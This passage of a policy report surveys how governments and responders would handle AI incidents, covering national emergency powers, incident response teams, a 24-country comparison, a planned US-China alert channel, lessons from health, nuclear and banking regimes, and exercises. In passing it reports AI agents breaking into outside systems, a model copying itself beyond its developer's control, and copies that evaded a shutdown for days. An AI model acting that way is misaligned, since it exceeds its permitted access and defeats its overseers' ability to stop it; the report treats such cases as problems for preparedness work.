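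Under the Act, ministers can make regulations only when the need is urgent and existing law may be insufficient, and the measures must be in proportion to the emergency. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

Even in the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers passed a new law instead of using these emergency powers, so it would be unwise to rely on the powers as the ordinary way to stop an AI system. They leave a wide gap between a request from the Institute and a declared emergency, and most of the incidents of 2026 would have fallen into that gap. Ministers also cannot use British regulations to switch off a model that runs in California.

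### China put AI into its general emergency system

China treats AI incidents as one kind of emergency among many. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The national emergency plan, which the central government revised in early 2025, applies this system nationwide and lists AI security among the risks that authorities must watch.

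TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has adapted the general scheme into guidance for companies that offer generative AI. Its response guide sorts incidents by type and severity, and covers preparation, monitoring, handling and review. A provider's duty officer can therefore use roughly the same stages and levels as local officials responding to a flood, which should make it easier to escalate an incident.

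The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator of AI services. Rules from 2023 allow it and other authorities to inspect providers, ask them to explain their training data and algorithms, and order them to suspend a service. If the State Council, China's cabinet, approves, the Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area to deal with a major threat to public order. The World Internet Conference notes that the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued policy guidance on AI agents in May 2026. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, is the technical team for network incidents.

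On paper, China has the most complete set of answers of any country here. It is harder to judge how well they work in practice, because there is little public evidence of Chinese authorities handling an incident caused by an AI agent. Many of the rules also exist mainly to control information, and a provider that can quickly remove forbidden content may not be prepared for an agent that hides its actions.

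### Australia, Japan and India

The Australian government has unusually direct powers to intervene in a serious cyber incident. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the home affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information from an infrastructure operator or direct it to act. As a last resort, if the prime minister and the defence minister agree, the Australian Signals Directorate can work on the operator's computers itself.

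The power would help if an AI agent were out of control in the systems of an Australian electricity company that could not cope. It would have done little in the Medicare case, because OpenAI held the missing evidence in the United States.

In Japan, a 2025 law on promoting AI created a strategic headquarters under the prime minister. The government can look into harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the law sets no penalties for those that refuse. Japan's AI Safety Institute supplies the response guidance. Another 2025 law allows the police, and in the gravest cases the armed forces, to enter and disable servers used in a cyberattack, normally with prior approval from an independent commission. The law takes effect in stages until 2027, and it looks like it could cover an AI agent attacking Japanese infrastructure from a rented server.

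India relies on CERT-In, its national computer emergency response team. CERT-In depends less on companies' goodwill than many of its counterparts do, because it can demand information from companies and give them binding directions. Its 2022 directions require companies to report attacks on AI systems, but are less clear about harm that an AI system causes by itself.

### The teams that would answer the call

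The model for all these teams dates from the Morris worm of 1988, when administrators had nobody to call. The US Defense Department then funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the first CERT. Most countries now have a CERT, which takes reports, warns possible victims, helps with forensic work and puts people who find software flaws in touch with the companies that can fix them.

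Carnegie Mellon set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023, in the institute that houses the original CERT. The team analyses flaws and attacks involving AI systems and coordinates the response with the companies concerned. It has experts in both incident handling and machine learning, a combination that few national CERTs have. But it cannot compel anyone to cooperate, and a team at one university could not help with several large incidents at once.

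AI security institutes test frontier models, so their staff can tell a minister what a stolen model can do or whether an agent is likely to try another route. But the institutes have mostly organised their work around planned evaluations that take weeks. Governments seldom publish the rotas and contracts that would show whether staff are on call at weekends.

The regulators who can demand records or order a withdrawal often know much less about the models than the institute does. The institute could lend them experts during an incident, but outside the EU, institutes generally depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. If an institute's findings lead straight to a fine, the company may give it less access next time. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing with companies beforehand that the institute will help regulators contain an incident but will not build the case for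 penalties. The liability relief under discussion in Washington is based on similar reasoning.

The AI Office avoids the handover because it has both roles. Developers may be less candid with it, however, because it can fine them.

### Extend the cyber teams or build new ones

Governments can add AI to the duties of their existing cyber teams or set up separate ones. The case for using the existing teams is strong because they already work at night, know the people at cloud providers and infrastructure companies, and have legal channels for sharing information. The most damaging control incidents of 2026 were intrusions, which these teams already deal with. A new team would need years to build these contacts. Between serious incidents it might have too little to do, and its best people would leave for better-paid jobs in industry.

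However, an AI system can cause serious harm without a security breach. MeriTalk's examples are incorrect outputs, unsafe decisions and unintended actions by a technically secure system. A cyber team that received a report of such a case might reasonably conclude that the case was outside its remit.

Trump's task force gave the science advisers three areas: cybersecurity, biological threats and control of the models themselves. CISA, the FBI and the NSA cover cybersecurity, and health agencies and laboratories cover biological threats, but no established emergency service covers control of the models. A new team would add most there, and it could be small. A dozen people who understand frontier models, sharing a duty rota and an operations room with the cyber team, would fill most of the gap. They would need standing agreements with the health authorities and the AI security institute, and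 technical contacts at each frontier developer.

This arrangement has a weakness too. In an organisation that handles hundreds of ordinary cyber incidents a year, managers will be tempted to borrow the AI staff for other work. A separate budget would partly protect them.

### Emergency powers and the risk of abuse

A response team can do little if a company refuses to cooperate and officials have no legal power to compel it. Governments therefore have a reasonable claim to some emergency powers over AI. But officials could misuse a power to cut off dangerous systems by cutting off a newspaper, a political opponent or a company the president dislikes.

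Network shutdowns show that the concern is realistic. Indian authorities cut off the internet in Kashmir in August 2019, citing public order. Residents had been offline for about five months when India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government must publish shutdown orders, that the orders must be necessary and proportionate, and that they cannot run indefinitely.

Old powers with vague limits carry the same risk. Section 706 of the US Communications Act lets the president take over or close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote it for telegraphs and telephones, and lawyers disagree about how much of the internet it covers. A president trying to stop a rogue AI would face that legal dispute during the emergency, and the law has few safeguards designed to prevent a president from using the power to silence critics.

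Governments in an emergency tend to stretch whatever law they have, so creating a narrow power is safer than refusing to legislate. The law could let a named official order a particular system isolated for 72 hours, based on written evidence that it is causing or about to cause serious harm. A judge would review the order before any extension. The official would have to publish the order once it was safe, and the state would compensate the company if the order proved groundless. The British Act already includes time limits and a parliamentary vote, and Japan's cyber law has an independent commission.

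Compensation can also help officials halt a service in time. They may hesitate too long if they fear a lawsuit, and a company that knows it will be repaid has less reason to resist.

A 72-hour limit would be too short for some cases, since OpenAI needed ten days to shut down every copy on its own machines. But a judge could extend the order before it expires, and a government that cannot persuade a judge in that time probably should not have the power to order a shutdown.

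### A comparison of 24 countries

The most systematic comparison of national arrangements is a report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Researchers there and at Renmin University wrote it with contributors from several countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi were among those who led it. The report covers 13 high-income countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, and three poorer ones: Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

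The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped these facts under 22 indicators and, for each indicator, placed every country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest). They chose not to give overall scores or rankings.

The table shows the tiers for emergency response. A plan counts only if it covers AI. Exercises and incidents count only if they involve AI and date from 2024 or later. "Recovery" requires proof that someone restored or corrected the system.

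| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A plan and a review, plus coordination or recovery, plus an exercise or a real incident |
| A | A plan, plus one of coordination, review or recovery, plus an exercise or a real incident |
| B | A plan, plus one of coordination, an exercise or a real incident |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real incident |
| D | None of these |

The researchers call arrangements in the top two tiers "relatively stable". Around 40% of the countries reached that level for emergency response, or about 10 of the 24. Related indicators put this figure in context:

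| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 10 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies | 6 |
| Controlling deployment, including the power to suspend a system | 5 |

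Far more countries monitor for AI incidents than can do much about them. Ten countries have good emergency arrangements, and five have good control over deployment. Even if all five are among the ten, about half of the ten could coordinate a response but would lack well-established means of suspending the system at fault. The report also finds that high-income countries are better prepared overall, but its main findings do not include an average for emergency response by income group.

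The researchers counted rules, obligations and reporting channels only if they address AI explicitly, so these numbers leave out general cybersecurity law. Australia therefore gets no credit for its power to intervene in infrastructure companies, although its ministers might use that power first in an AI incident. A government that has extended its cyber arrangements to cover AI incidents without mentioning AI in them could look less prepared than one that has a new AI plan but no staff to carry it out.

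The researchers counted EU rules towards the scores of France, Germany and Italy, even though the Commission, not the three governments, enforces those on general-purpose models. The evidence stops at 31 August 2026, so it omits the US task force and the October practices, and it predates the Australian government's discovery of the Medicare incident. Because the researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, secretive governments will tend to score lower than they deserve.

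### The arrangements side by side

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. "Stop" means a legal power to halt or withdraw an AI system, or to cut it off from a network.

| | Who leads | Plan that covers AI | Power to compel information | Power to stop a system | Technical team to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Super Intelligence Force coordinates; the FBI and CISA handle intrusions | No single plan; Action Plan tasks and voluntary practices | Through investigations and courts | No general power; court orders in some cases | NIST's AI centre, NSA, CISA |
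| European Union | AI Office for general-purpose models; member states for most AI systems | Cyber blueprint, not written for AI | Yes, from developers of general-purpose models | Yes, but slow, and probably not for unreleased models | AI Office; national cyber teams |
| United Kingdom | Science department for AI policy; COBR in a crisis | Apparently only general crisis arrangements | Only through sector regulators and police | Emergency regulations, under strict conditions | AI Security Institute; National Cyber Security Centre |
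| China | Cyberspace Administration for AI services | National emergency plan; TC260 guide | Yes | Yes, including local network restrictions | CNCERT |
| Australia | Home affairs minister for serious infrastructure incidents | General arrangements, under review | Yes, from infrastructure operators | Directions to operators; direct intervention as a last resort | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Japan | Strategic headquarters under the prime minister | Guidance from its AI Safety Institute | Weak for AI companies | Disabling attacking servers, in stages until 2027 | AI Safety Institute; national cyber teams |
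| India | CERT-In for cyber incidents | Reporting rules that mention attacks on AI systems | Yes | Binding directions from CERT-In; network shutdowns | CERT-In |

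## Coordinating across borders and between companies

Most of governments' powers over AI companies stop at their own borders. In the Medicare case, Australian investigators had to rely on OpenAI for much of the evidence. Companies similarly depend on one another, since a victim needs the developer to switch off its agent and the developer has to leave the cleanup of the network to the victim.

When an incident crosses a border, up to four things have to cross it as well:

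- an alert, so that people in the other country know to look for trouble
- technical evidence, such as server addresses, stolen credentials and a record of what the agent did
- a request to act, when the only people who can legally switch off a machine are in another country
- a public account that doesn't contradict what the other governments involved are saying

The alert is the easiest to send, because it can be two sentences long and go out before anyone knows the cause. Evidence is harder to share because it may contain personal data or trade secrets, and a request to act is useless unless it reaches someone with the authority to act. The public account matters most between rivals, because a government that doesn't know whose model broke into its systems could easily accuse the wrong country. In July, Hugging Face worked for days without knowing whose model had broken in.

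### Who would have to call whom

Suppose an American company tests an agent on servers it rents in Finland. The agent breaks into the computers that schedule ships at a Brazilian port, and the port's staff are the first to notice.

| Call | What the caller wants | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| The port to CERT.br, Brazil's national response team | Help in finding the source | Nobody knows yet that the intruder is an AI agent |
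| CERT.br to Finland's National Cyber Security Centre | Someone to trace the server and cut it off | The Finnish centre may be able to ask but not to order |
| The Finnish centre to the data-centre operator | The customer's name | Privacy rules |
| The operator to the American developer | An engineer who can stop the agent | A complaints mailbox that nobody reads at night |
| The developer to the port | Permission to send transcripts and a list of credentials to replace | The developer's lawyers |
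| Brazilian police to Finnish and American police | Records for an investigation | Formal requests for evidence can take months |
| Brazil's foreign ministry to the US State Department | An assurance that this was not an attack | No agreed contact for AI incidents |

If the developer notices first, it can stop the agent and call the port directly, which makes most of the other calls unnecessary or much less urgent. In Australia's case, it took 84 days for a developer to call.

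Police can use the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, to get data in another country preserved quickly. Each member country, including Brazil, Finland and the United States, keeps a contact on duty at all hours who can arrange for a company to preserve data. This only stops the company from deleting the records, and police usually need a separate legal request to obtain them. Police also need to suspect a crime, which can be hard to justify if the agent did something that nobody intended.

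### The channel between the United States and China

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same words but called the technology AI. Both governments announced only an agreement to create the channel, not its launch.

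The governments had modest aims. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". On 28 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had moved towards the American preference for narrow warning arrangements. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep in contact through the dialogue, Sputnik reported.

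Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. The Greek news site InfoCom had noted in September that the channel also had no start date.

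It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but by early December neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but this did not settle how the channel would work.

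The threshold for a call will be hard to agree on. For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked several American specialists what should trigger one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

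Triolo added that both governments first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Without a federal rule, American officials could pass on only what a company chose to tell them or what a state agency forwarded.

The channel is also unusual because it runs through the trade talks. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first AI dialogue there in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement carried by Wallstreetcn. Both men can reach their presidents, and their teams meet often. But neither runs a technical agency, and a trade dispute could interrupt contact on AI. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

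### Networks that governments and responders already use

Technical teams have much more practice at this than diplomats. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) was founded in 1990, a year after a computer worm spread through research networks and the teams fighting it struggled to reach one another. It now has more than 700 member teams in companies, universities and governments. Members use the network to find counterparts abroad and send them evidence, marked with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share it. They can also ask for help in taking a server offline, though no member has to comply with a request.

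This kind of contact can continue despite political tension. Chatham House, the London think tank, cites WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017, as a case where experts could work together outside normal diplomacy. But political disputes sometimes interrupt it, as when FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls.

The EU has the most developed cross-border arrangements. National response teams exchange technical details through one network, while the officials who manage cyber crises use another, EU-CyCLONe, to agree on an assessment of the situation and brief ministers. An essential company must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and the authority must inform any other member states affected. The EU also keeps a reserve of private incident responders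 under contract that member states can call in. These arrangements would work for an agent that broke into computers across Europe, but they were not designed for an AI system that caused harm without a security breach.

Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, set up the international network of AI security institutes in 2024, without China. Its staff have tested models together and compared methods, so they could help judge what a runaway model can do. But the network is a forum for measurement science and has no duty desk or procedure for handling an incident. Chatham House would like it to host rapid-response teams, starting with allied countries that already trust one another with intelligence. Starting with allies is sensible for speed, but it would leave out China, the country with which the United States is most likely to have a dangerous misunderstanding.

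| Arrangement | During an incident | Main limit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Should carry alerts once it is running | No known staff, threshold or start date |
| FIRST and regional CERT networks | Exchange evidence and request takedowns | Voluntary; built for security breaches |
| EU cyber networks and reserve | Warn, coordinate, send responders | Cover cyber incidents within the EU |
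| Network of AI security institutes | Informal advice at most | Organised for research and testing |
| UN directory of cyber contacts | Lets a government find the right official abroad | Contacts need not know about AI or have power to act |
| OECD, G7 and UN forums on AI | Discussion only | Meet too slowly |

A UN directory that opened in 2024 lists diplomatic and technical contacts in more than 100 countries for responding to cyber incidents. Governments could probably extend it to AI incidents faster than they could build something new.

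The forums in the last row are useful between incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects news reports of AI incidents and has published a common format for describing them. The G7 countries have a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and companies publish reports on how they follow it. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss policy. Chatham House considers such forums too slow for an emergency, but thinks they can supply the shared vocabulary officials will need when they speak privately during one.

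### How countries warn each other of disease

Governments have had to solve similar problems before. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their present form in 2005, bind nearly every country. Each must name a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Local health workers report unusual outbreaks upwards, and national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. They ask four questions:

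1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If a country answers "yes" to two of the questions, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case requires notification, and officials skip the questions. WHO may also act on unofficial sources, such as news reports. It then asks the government to confirm the information, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

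The early days of COVID-19 show the limits of these rules. WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a website in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked the Chinese authorities about it the next day. They replied on 3 January, a day late, and WHO had no way to penalise them. Governments can also suffer for reporting promptly. In November 2021, South African scientists announced the Omicron variant within days of identifying it, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa.

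### Nuclear accidents

The two nuclear conventions came out of a failure to warn. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, countries meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted one convention on notification and another on assistance.

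Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a country must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send further data as it arrives. The IAEA runs an emergency centre around the clock, and each country names a contact. Officials also share a seven-level scale for nuclear events, so they do not have to define "serious" during a crisis.

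Under the assistance treaty, a country in trouble can ask any other member for experts or equipment. Members tell the IAEA beforehand what they could send, and the treaty settles questions that would otherwise cause delay, such as who pays and what legal protection visiting staff have. The country that asked keeps overall control of the work on its territory.

The duty to notify does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. Countries may choose to report them, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would. Leaving these accidents out of the binding requirement made agreement possible.

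### Banks that operate in many countries

Financial regulators prepare for crises company by company. When Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in 2008, the authorities in each country largely tried to protect the part of the bank under their jurisdiction. The Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, responded with new standards. For every bank whose failure could damage the world economy, the home regulator and the most important foreign regulators now form a crisis management group. They agree in writing what information they will share and draw up a plan for closing the bank.

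Regulators had such a plan for Credit Suisse when it ran into trouble in March 2023, but the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead. The Financial Stability Board's review found that years of preparation had helped the authorities work together, even though they didn't use the plan. It also found that applying the plan across borders would have raised unresolved legal problems, including under US securities law.

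Central banks go further and commit resources in advance. Since 2013, six have had standing agreements to lend each other their currencies. When markets seized up in March 2020, they could make these loans cheaper and more frequent within days because the agreements already existed.

### What carries over to AI

The simplest parts carry over best to AI. A government can name a contact for AI incidents this year, without a treaty. Governments can also agree on a few questions that a duty officer can answer and a short list of events that always require a call. Gomez and colleagues already borrow this structure for their eight-step test. The crisis management group might suit AI even better, because so few companies train the most capable models. A group for OpenAI, for example, could include the US government, the countries that host its largest data centres and a few countries whose public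 services depend on its models.

Other parts depend on conditions that AI lacks:

**Verification.** Radiation and viruses cross borders, so other countries can discover an accident that a government conceals. But an AI agent that misbehaves inside a developer's test environment may leave no trace outside it. If the agent breaks into a foreign system, the victim can see the intrusion but often can't tell whose agent it was. No international body has inspectors who could investigate AI incidents on site.

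**Commercial secrecy.** A bank's regulators can demand its records because the bank needs their permission to operate. Most governments license neither AI models nor their developers, so they can't demand records on the same basis. A developer may also fear that foreign officials will pass what they learn to its competitors, and a transcript of an agent's reasoning could reveal much about how the company trained the agent.

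Nuclear negotiators could separate power stations from warheads fairly cleanly, but an army and a hospital can use the same AI model. So a government might refuse to report a civilian incident if doing so would expose a weakness in a military system. Exempting military systems would still be worthwhile if it brought rival countries into an agreement on everything else.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that the older systems improved over decades, as officials corrected the faults each accident exposed. AI incidents may develop too fast and do too much harm for governments to learn in the same way. They are also harder to categorize. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

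### Why everyone prepares too little

Mengesha thinks coordination is lacking because a company that prepares for incidents pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a cloud provider spends $20 million on a team that can isolate a runaway agent within minutes. Much of the benefit goes to other developers, their customers and the public, so the provider's competitors can save the money and still enjoy most of the protection. If every company reasons this way, they all end up with less protection than they would have been willing to pay for together.

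Companies have other reasons not to publish triggers such as "if X happens, we will withdraw the model". A published trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens the company's position in talks with regulators. Good triggers take work to write, and keeping the underlying data current costs money every year. A trigger that goes off needlessly can also discredit the scheme.

Uncertainty about other people's plans makes matters worse. Mengesha cites laboratory experiments in which players must together pay enough to prevent a simulated climate disaster. When the players do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to hold back. The players risk small sums, so the result is only suggestive for companies with billions at stake. But AI companies are also unsure where the danger begins and what their rivals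 would do.

His remedy is for everyone to show their plans in advance. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans in a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. For each one, an organisation would set out what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside. The registry's staff would then compare the filings. Here are three that might look sensible separately:

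| Who files | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An agent runs on a machine the developer does not control | Ask the cloud provider for a copy of the machine, to find out what the agent did |
| Cloud provider | An account attacks other systems | Delete its machines within an hour |
| Hospital group | Its cloud service fails | Switch to a backup in the same cloud account |

Comparing them shows that the cloud provider would destroy the evidence the developer needs. The hospital group would lose its backup along with its main system if the agent had got into its account. All three could fix these problems beforehand with little effort, but probably none would discover them alone.

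Mengesha argues that openness about plans may achieve much of what binding commitments would and be easier politically. He also proposes incentives, because companies could otherwise file empty promises. Good plans might earn a company access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

The bond could backfire, since a company that loses money for ignoring a trigger has a reason to set the trigger very high. Spies and attackers would also want access to the registry, because they could learn exactly how much they can do before anyone responds. Mengesha suggests restricting access to the filings, which would help but would also hide them from outside critics. The hardest problem is that no public authority has power over companies in the United States, the European Union and China. A more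 realistic start would be for each country to keep its own registry and compare selected plans with its allies.

### Agreements drafted before the crisis

Chatham House recommends that officials draft international agreements in advance, because ministers in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch. The drafters would settle the purpose, the main obligations and the technical language, and leave the most contentious questions, such as enforcement and how to share the costs, until governments were ready to adopt the text. The drafts should come in parts, so that a government facing a biological threat need not adopt rules written for a financial one. They should also rely on existing enforcement bodies wherever possible.

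A government gives up little by agreeing to a draft, because it hasn't yet promised to obey it. Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it. The example shows that a draft can be useful years after it is written, but the amendment followed long negotiations rather than a sudden emergency.

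The nuclear conventions are a better precedent. Countries could agree on them within five months of Chernobyl partly because in 1984 and 1985 IAEA experts had already written guidelines on emergency assistance and accident reporting. Governments had shown little interest in making those guidelines binding until the accident.

Existing institutions could prepare some procedures without waiting for a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's technology office write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. It also recommends joint attribution, in which several countries investigate together and publicly name the cause. A shared finding is harder to dismiss as propaganda, but investigators need access to the evidence, as the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 shows. In an AI incident, the developer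 would hold much of that evidence.

### Rivals may conceal incidents or exploit them

A government has reasons not to tell a rival that one of its models has gone wrong. The report could reveal a weakness or a hacking capability that the rival did not know about. The rival might copy the method or use the news to embarrass the government that shared it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent himself called Chinese AI models "dangerous" on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting.

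Hotlines have also failed for political reasons. China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications alongside the AI channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so both evidently still see a gap in how their militaries communicate during a crisis.

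Governments would still make some calls out of self-interest. If an American AI agent got loose in a Chinese power company's network, Washington would badly want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Governments have the strongest reason to use the channel for incidents that could be mistaken for attacks, and very little reason to use it for an embarrassing failure that nobody else has noticed. They can also limit what they reveal. A first alert needs to identify the systems at risk and state that the intrusion was unintended, but it doesn't need to explain how the agent got in.

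Beijing might still doubt the message, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Offering to stop the agent at once, and then visibly stopping it, would be more convincing than assurances alone.

### Competition law

Companies also worry about US and European antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing on how much to produce or when to release it. If four developers agreed to suspend their most capable models after an incident, a customer could argue that they had unlawfully restricted supply, whatever their motive.

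Sharing a warning carries much less antitrust risk than jointly deciding to stop selling something. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 adds an explicit exemption for as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Neither the statement nor the act clearly protects a joint decision to stop sales. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its members exchange warnings, and each company decides how to respond.

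In most incidents, companies can respond adequately on their own. A developer that learns of a dangerous flaw can withdraw its own model without asking anyone. But sometimes no company wants to stop alone because its customers would move to a rival. A government could then order or request a pause, which would reduce the companies' antitrust risk, particularly if it were an order. The Justice Department also reviews proposed business arrangements in advance and says whether it would challenge them. That process takes months, so developers would have to submit a plan for a joint pause well before they needed it.

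### Commitments too vague to bind

Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. Either government could therefore claim to be complying regardless of what it does.

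The incident channel could have the same outcome if the text says only "serious incidents". Defenders of loose wording can fairly reply that rivals would not have signed anything stricter. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

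An alert channel with a narrow scope can still have precise rules, though. The United States and China could leave out military systems and inspections and still agree on a duty office in each capital, a standard first message, a one-hour deadline to acknowledge it, and two or three events that always require a call. An obvious event to start with would be finding an AI agent inside the other country's power grid.

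## Rehearsing the response with exercises

In an exercise, people practise their part in an invented incident. For example, if the United States and China each open a duty office for AI incidents, the simplest way to test whether the offices work is to call one at three in the morning. An exercise can reveal an outdated phone number, or two agencies that each expect the other to lead, before the mistake does any harm.

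Many AI response plans might fail such a test. A London meeting in December 2025 brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from frontier AI companies and AI security institutes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on that meeting, reports that response capacity often exists "on paper only". Staff may never have trained on the plan, or may have trained so long ago that they have forgotten it. New AI capabilities can also make a procedure obsolete before anyone uses it.

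This is informed opinion, not a measurement. The session was closed and the summary is anonymous, so outsiders can't tell who made the point or how many plans that person had seen. The Future Society, which campaigns for better preparedness, analysed the transcripts itself and states that the points do not represent a consensus. However, confidentiality probably made participants franker, and OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June 2026 fits what they described.

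### Discussion, drill and simulation

| Kind | What people do | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, or tabletop exercise | Talk through their decisions as a facilitator describes the incident | Disputes over who decides, missing legal powers, conflicting expectations | How long each step takes, and whether the tools work |
| Functional drill | Carry out one part of the plan, such as cancelling a set of credentials | Real times, broken tools, incomplete lists | Problems between teams that are not taking part |
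| Full simulation | Respond together in real time, on real equipment or a realistic copy | How one organisation's delay holds up the others | Little, but it takes months to prepare and is too expensive to repeat often |

OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 missed one version of its research model for days. In a tabletop exercise, an executive would have said "stop every copy" and the facilitator would have moved on without testing whether engineers could do it. A drill might have exposed the gap if engineers had tried to stop every copy of a harmless model while a colleague looked for any that were still running.

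Past incidents are a good source of drills. In *AI-IRS*, a talk for Japan's AI Safety Institute, Nimura (2026) proposes recreating real incidents in the environment where the AI system operates, because its behaviour there depends on live data, users and tools. Staff would check how quickly they can locate the fault and whether they can stop only the affected components while people take over the work. The method does little to test the organisation around the system, so a company would also have to test whether anyone gives the order to stop.

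### How to design an exercise

Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* reports that Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, starts by asking clients why they want one. Another specialist warns that teams without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". "Test our AI response" is too vague an aim. A team could instead test whether the duty engineer can, within 15 minutes on a Sunday, reach someone authorized to stop a training run, which observers can time.

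The players should be the people who would make the decisions in a real incident. A deputy who plays the minister may learn a lot, but the exercise won't show whether the minister would answer the phone or agree to a shutdown. Senior people rarely have half a day free, so they can stay at their normal work while the other players try to reach them, which is also more realistic.

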